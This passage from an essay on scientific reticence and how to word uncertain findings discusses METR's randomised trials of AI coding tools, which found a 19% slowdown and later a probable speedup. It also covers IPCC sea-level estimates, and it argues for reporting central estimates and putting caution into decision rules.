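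Both men linked this to the fear of attack. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

Brysse and colleagues think that outside pressure only partly explains why scientists understate findings, because scientists also admire restraint. They found a similar reluctance in the debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, where no industry had anything to lose. If researchers treat the less dramatic of two estimates as the more objective one, the bias will feel like good judgement. Researchers can check for this by asking how they would have worded the opposite result, which makes them apply the same standard of evidence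 to both.

### How METR worded a surprising result

In 2025 METR had to report a result that conflicted with what many of its own staff believed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had run a randomised trial with 16 programmers. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the researchers in effect tossed a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. The effect was

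*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a positive number means that the tasks took longer with AI. The result was 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. A simple ratio of the averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but judging by the programmers' own forecasts, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, the figure Becker and colleagues put in their summary.

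METR later explained how it chose the title for the main chart. It expected people to share the chart without the paper, so many would read only the title. It considered using the paper's neutral title, but thought readers would then draw their own conclusions, knowing less about the study than METR did. That left two candidates, "AI Slows Down Developers" and "Developers Overestimate Speedup".

METR had good reason to emphasise the programmers' misjudgement rather than the slowdown. The evidence for the misjudgement was stronger. In a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale, the measured effect was about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but about 5 from the 20% time saving that the programmers thought they had made. METR also expected the misjudgement to occur in more settings than the slowdown. Many of its researchers thought that AI was already impressive and improving fast, and worried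 that the world was unprepared for it. They had recently published evidence that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two, and they feared that readers would take the new result to mean that AI tools were useless.

METR chose to emphasise the slowdown anyway, because it was confident in the measurement and thought "overestimate" understated what it had found. It also recognised that its staff might be wrong about AI, in which case playing down the slowdown would push readers towards the same mistake. METR added as much context to the title and subtitle as it could, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

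This was the right choice, and Israel's account of inference explains why. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" is true, but a reader would naturally assume that there had been some speedup, because a slowdown would normally be mentioned in the title. The reader might conclude that AI had saved 10% of the time, when the tasks had taken 19% longer. The rejected title would have understated the finding, although its claim had the stronger evidence. The chosen phrase overstates the finding if it is read without the added context, because it then sounds like a general truth about AI. In its announcement, as quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), METR also called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

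That qualification soon mattered. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported in February that it had gone badly. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). But some programmers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people.

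METR concluded that AI had probably sped these programmers up by early 2026, that its estimate was likely to be a lower bound on the benefit, and that the data were "only very weak evidence" about its size. METR gave a reason for each of these strong hedges and described new study designs that might remove them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a 6% speedup overall, and 12% for tasks on which the programmers had expected AI to help substantially. This reanalysis could not recover the tasks that the programmers hadn't submitted.

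The second report also shows how a careful writer can still mislead readers. METR described the result for the returning programmers as a "speedup of -18%" because a negative number means less time in its formula, but the phrase sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The reviewers apparently thought the estimate had gone from 19% slower to 18% slower, when it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. The mistake would have been much less likely if METR had written "tasks took 18% less time".

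METR next investigated the question with a survey, and reported in May 2026 that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between programmers' estimates and their measured times.

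### The case for deliberate caution

Some people would defend understatement or overstatement when one kind of error does much more damage than the other. For example, people may get hurt if an evaluator makes a dangerous model sound safe, whereas making a safe model sound dangerous may delay a release by a few weeks. Brysse and colleagues make a related point about statistics, where researchers by convention guard more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects. Which error does more harm depends on the case.

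The argument has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose the makers of the invented test may report only one number, and each point too low does nine times as much harm as each point too high. They should raise the number until the chance that the true rate is lower is nine times the chance that it is higher, which means 90% and 10%. If the interval describes how likely each possible true rate is, the best single number is 1.28 standard errors above the estimate, or 23.6%.

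But 23.6% is the best number only for readers who weigh overestimates against underestimates in that ratio. Someone using the model for a pub quiz would weigh them differently from a hospital. If the makers publish 23.6% as though it were their estimate, they have chosen the weighting for both. A careful reader who doesn't know about the adjustment may then add the same margin again and arrive at about 27%. If two or three more people do the same, readers can no longer tell what the test found.

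A cautious estimate can also be either low or high. Brysse and colleagues call the IPCC's low predictions of sea-level rise conservative, meaning that the scientists avoided claiming too much. An engineer designing a sea wall would use "conservative" for a high prediction. Similarly, a cautious claim about a model's skill at hacking could be low if the worry is hype, or high if the worry is an attack. If a report describes its figure only as "conservative", two readers could correct it in opposite directions.

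Evaluators can avoid this by printing a cautious bound beside the central estimate and labelling both. They could write, "Our best estimate is 20%. For decisions where underestimating the rate would be harmful, we suggest using 23.6%. We think there is about a 10% chance that the true rate is higher than that." Readers with other priorities can ignore the second number or calculate a different one.

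The IPCC had a similar option in its 2007 report. Scientists had recently seen parts of the Antarctic ice sheet changing faster than their models predicted. The report's authors considered presenting their projection of sea-level rise as a probable lower bound, because it left out any future speeding up of the ice. They instead published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with caveats about the omission. Individual scientists soon gave estimates as high as two metres. Some of the report's authors told Brysse and colleagues that the range was the best judgement possible at the time, and that may be true. But they could have called it a lower bound without any new science, and planners would then have known in which direction it was likely to be wrong. METR gave its readers this information in February 2026, when it published its estimates and said that the real benefit of AI was probably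 larger.

A label saying whether a number is a central estimate or a bound may not survive, because journalists and busy officials repeat only the number. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called this problem a "double ethical bind": scientists have to be honest about every doubt, but they also need simple statements to get the public's attention. He hoped to do both. When there is room for only one number, the central estimate is the better choice, because readers will assume that is what the number is. If the evidence supports only a bound, as when a test finds no failures, the writer can put "less than" before the number and still fit it in a headline.

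Caution then belongs in the decision rule. The developer of the invented model might decide in advance not to release it unless the upper end of the 95% interval is below 25%. With an upper end of 25.5%, the model would fail, and anyone could see both the evidence and the margin of safety. If the developer later concluded that the rule was too strict, it could argue openly for a different threshold without changing the finding of 20%.
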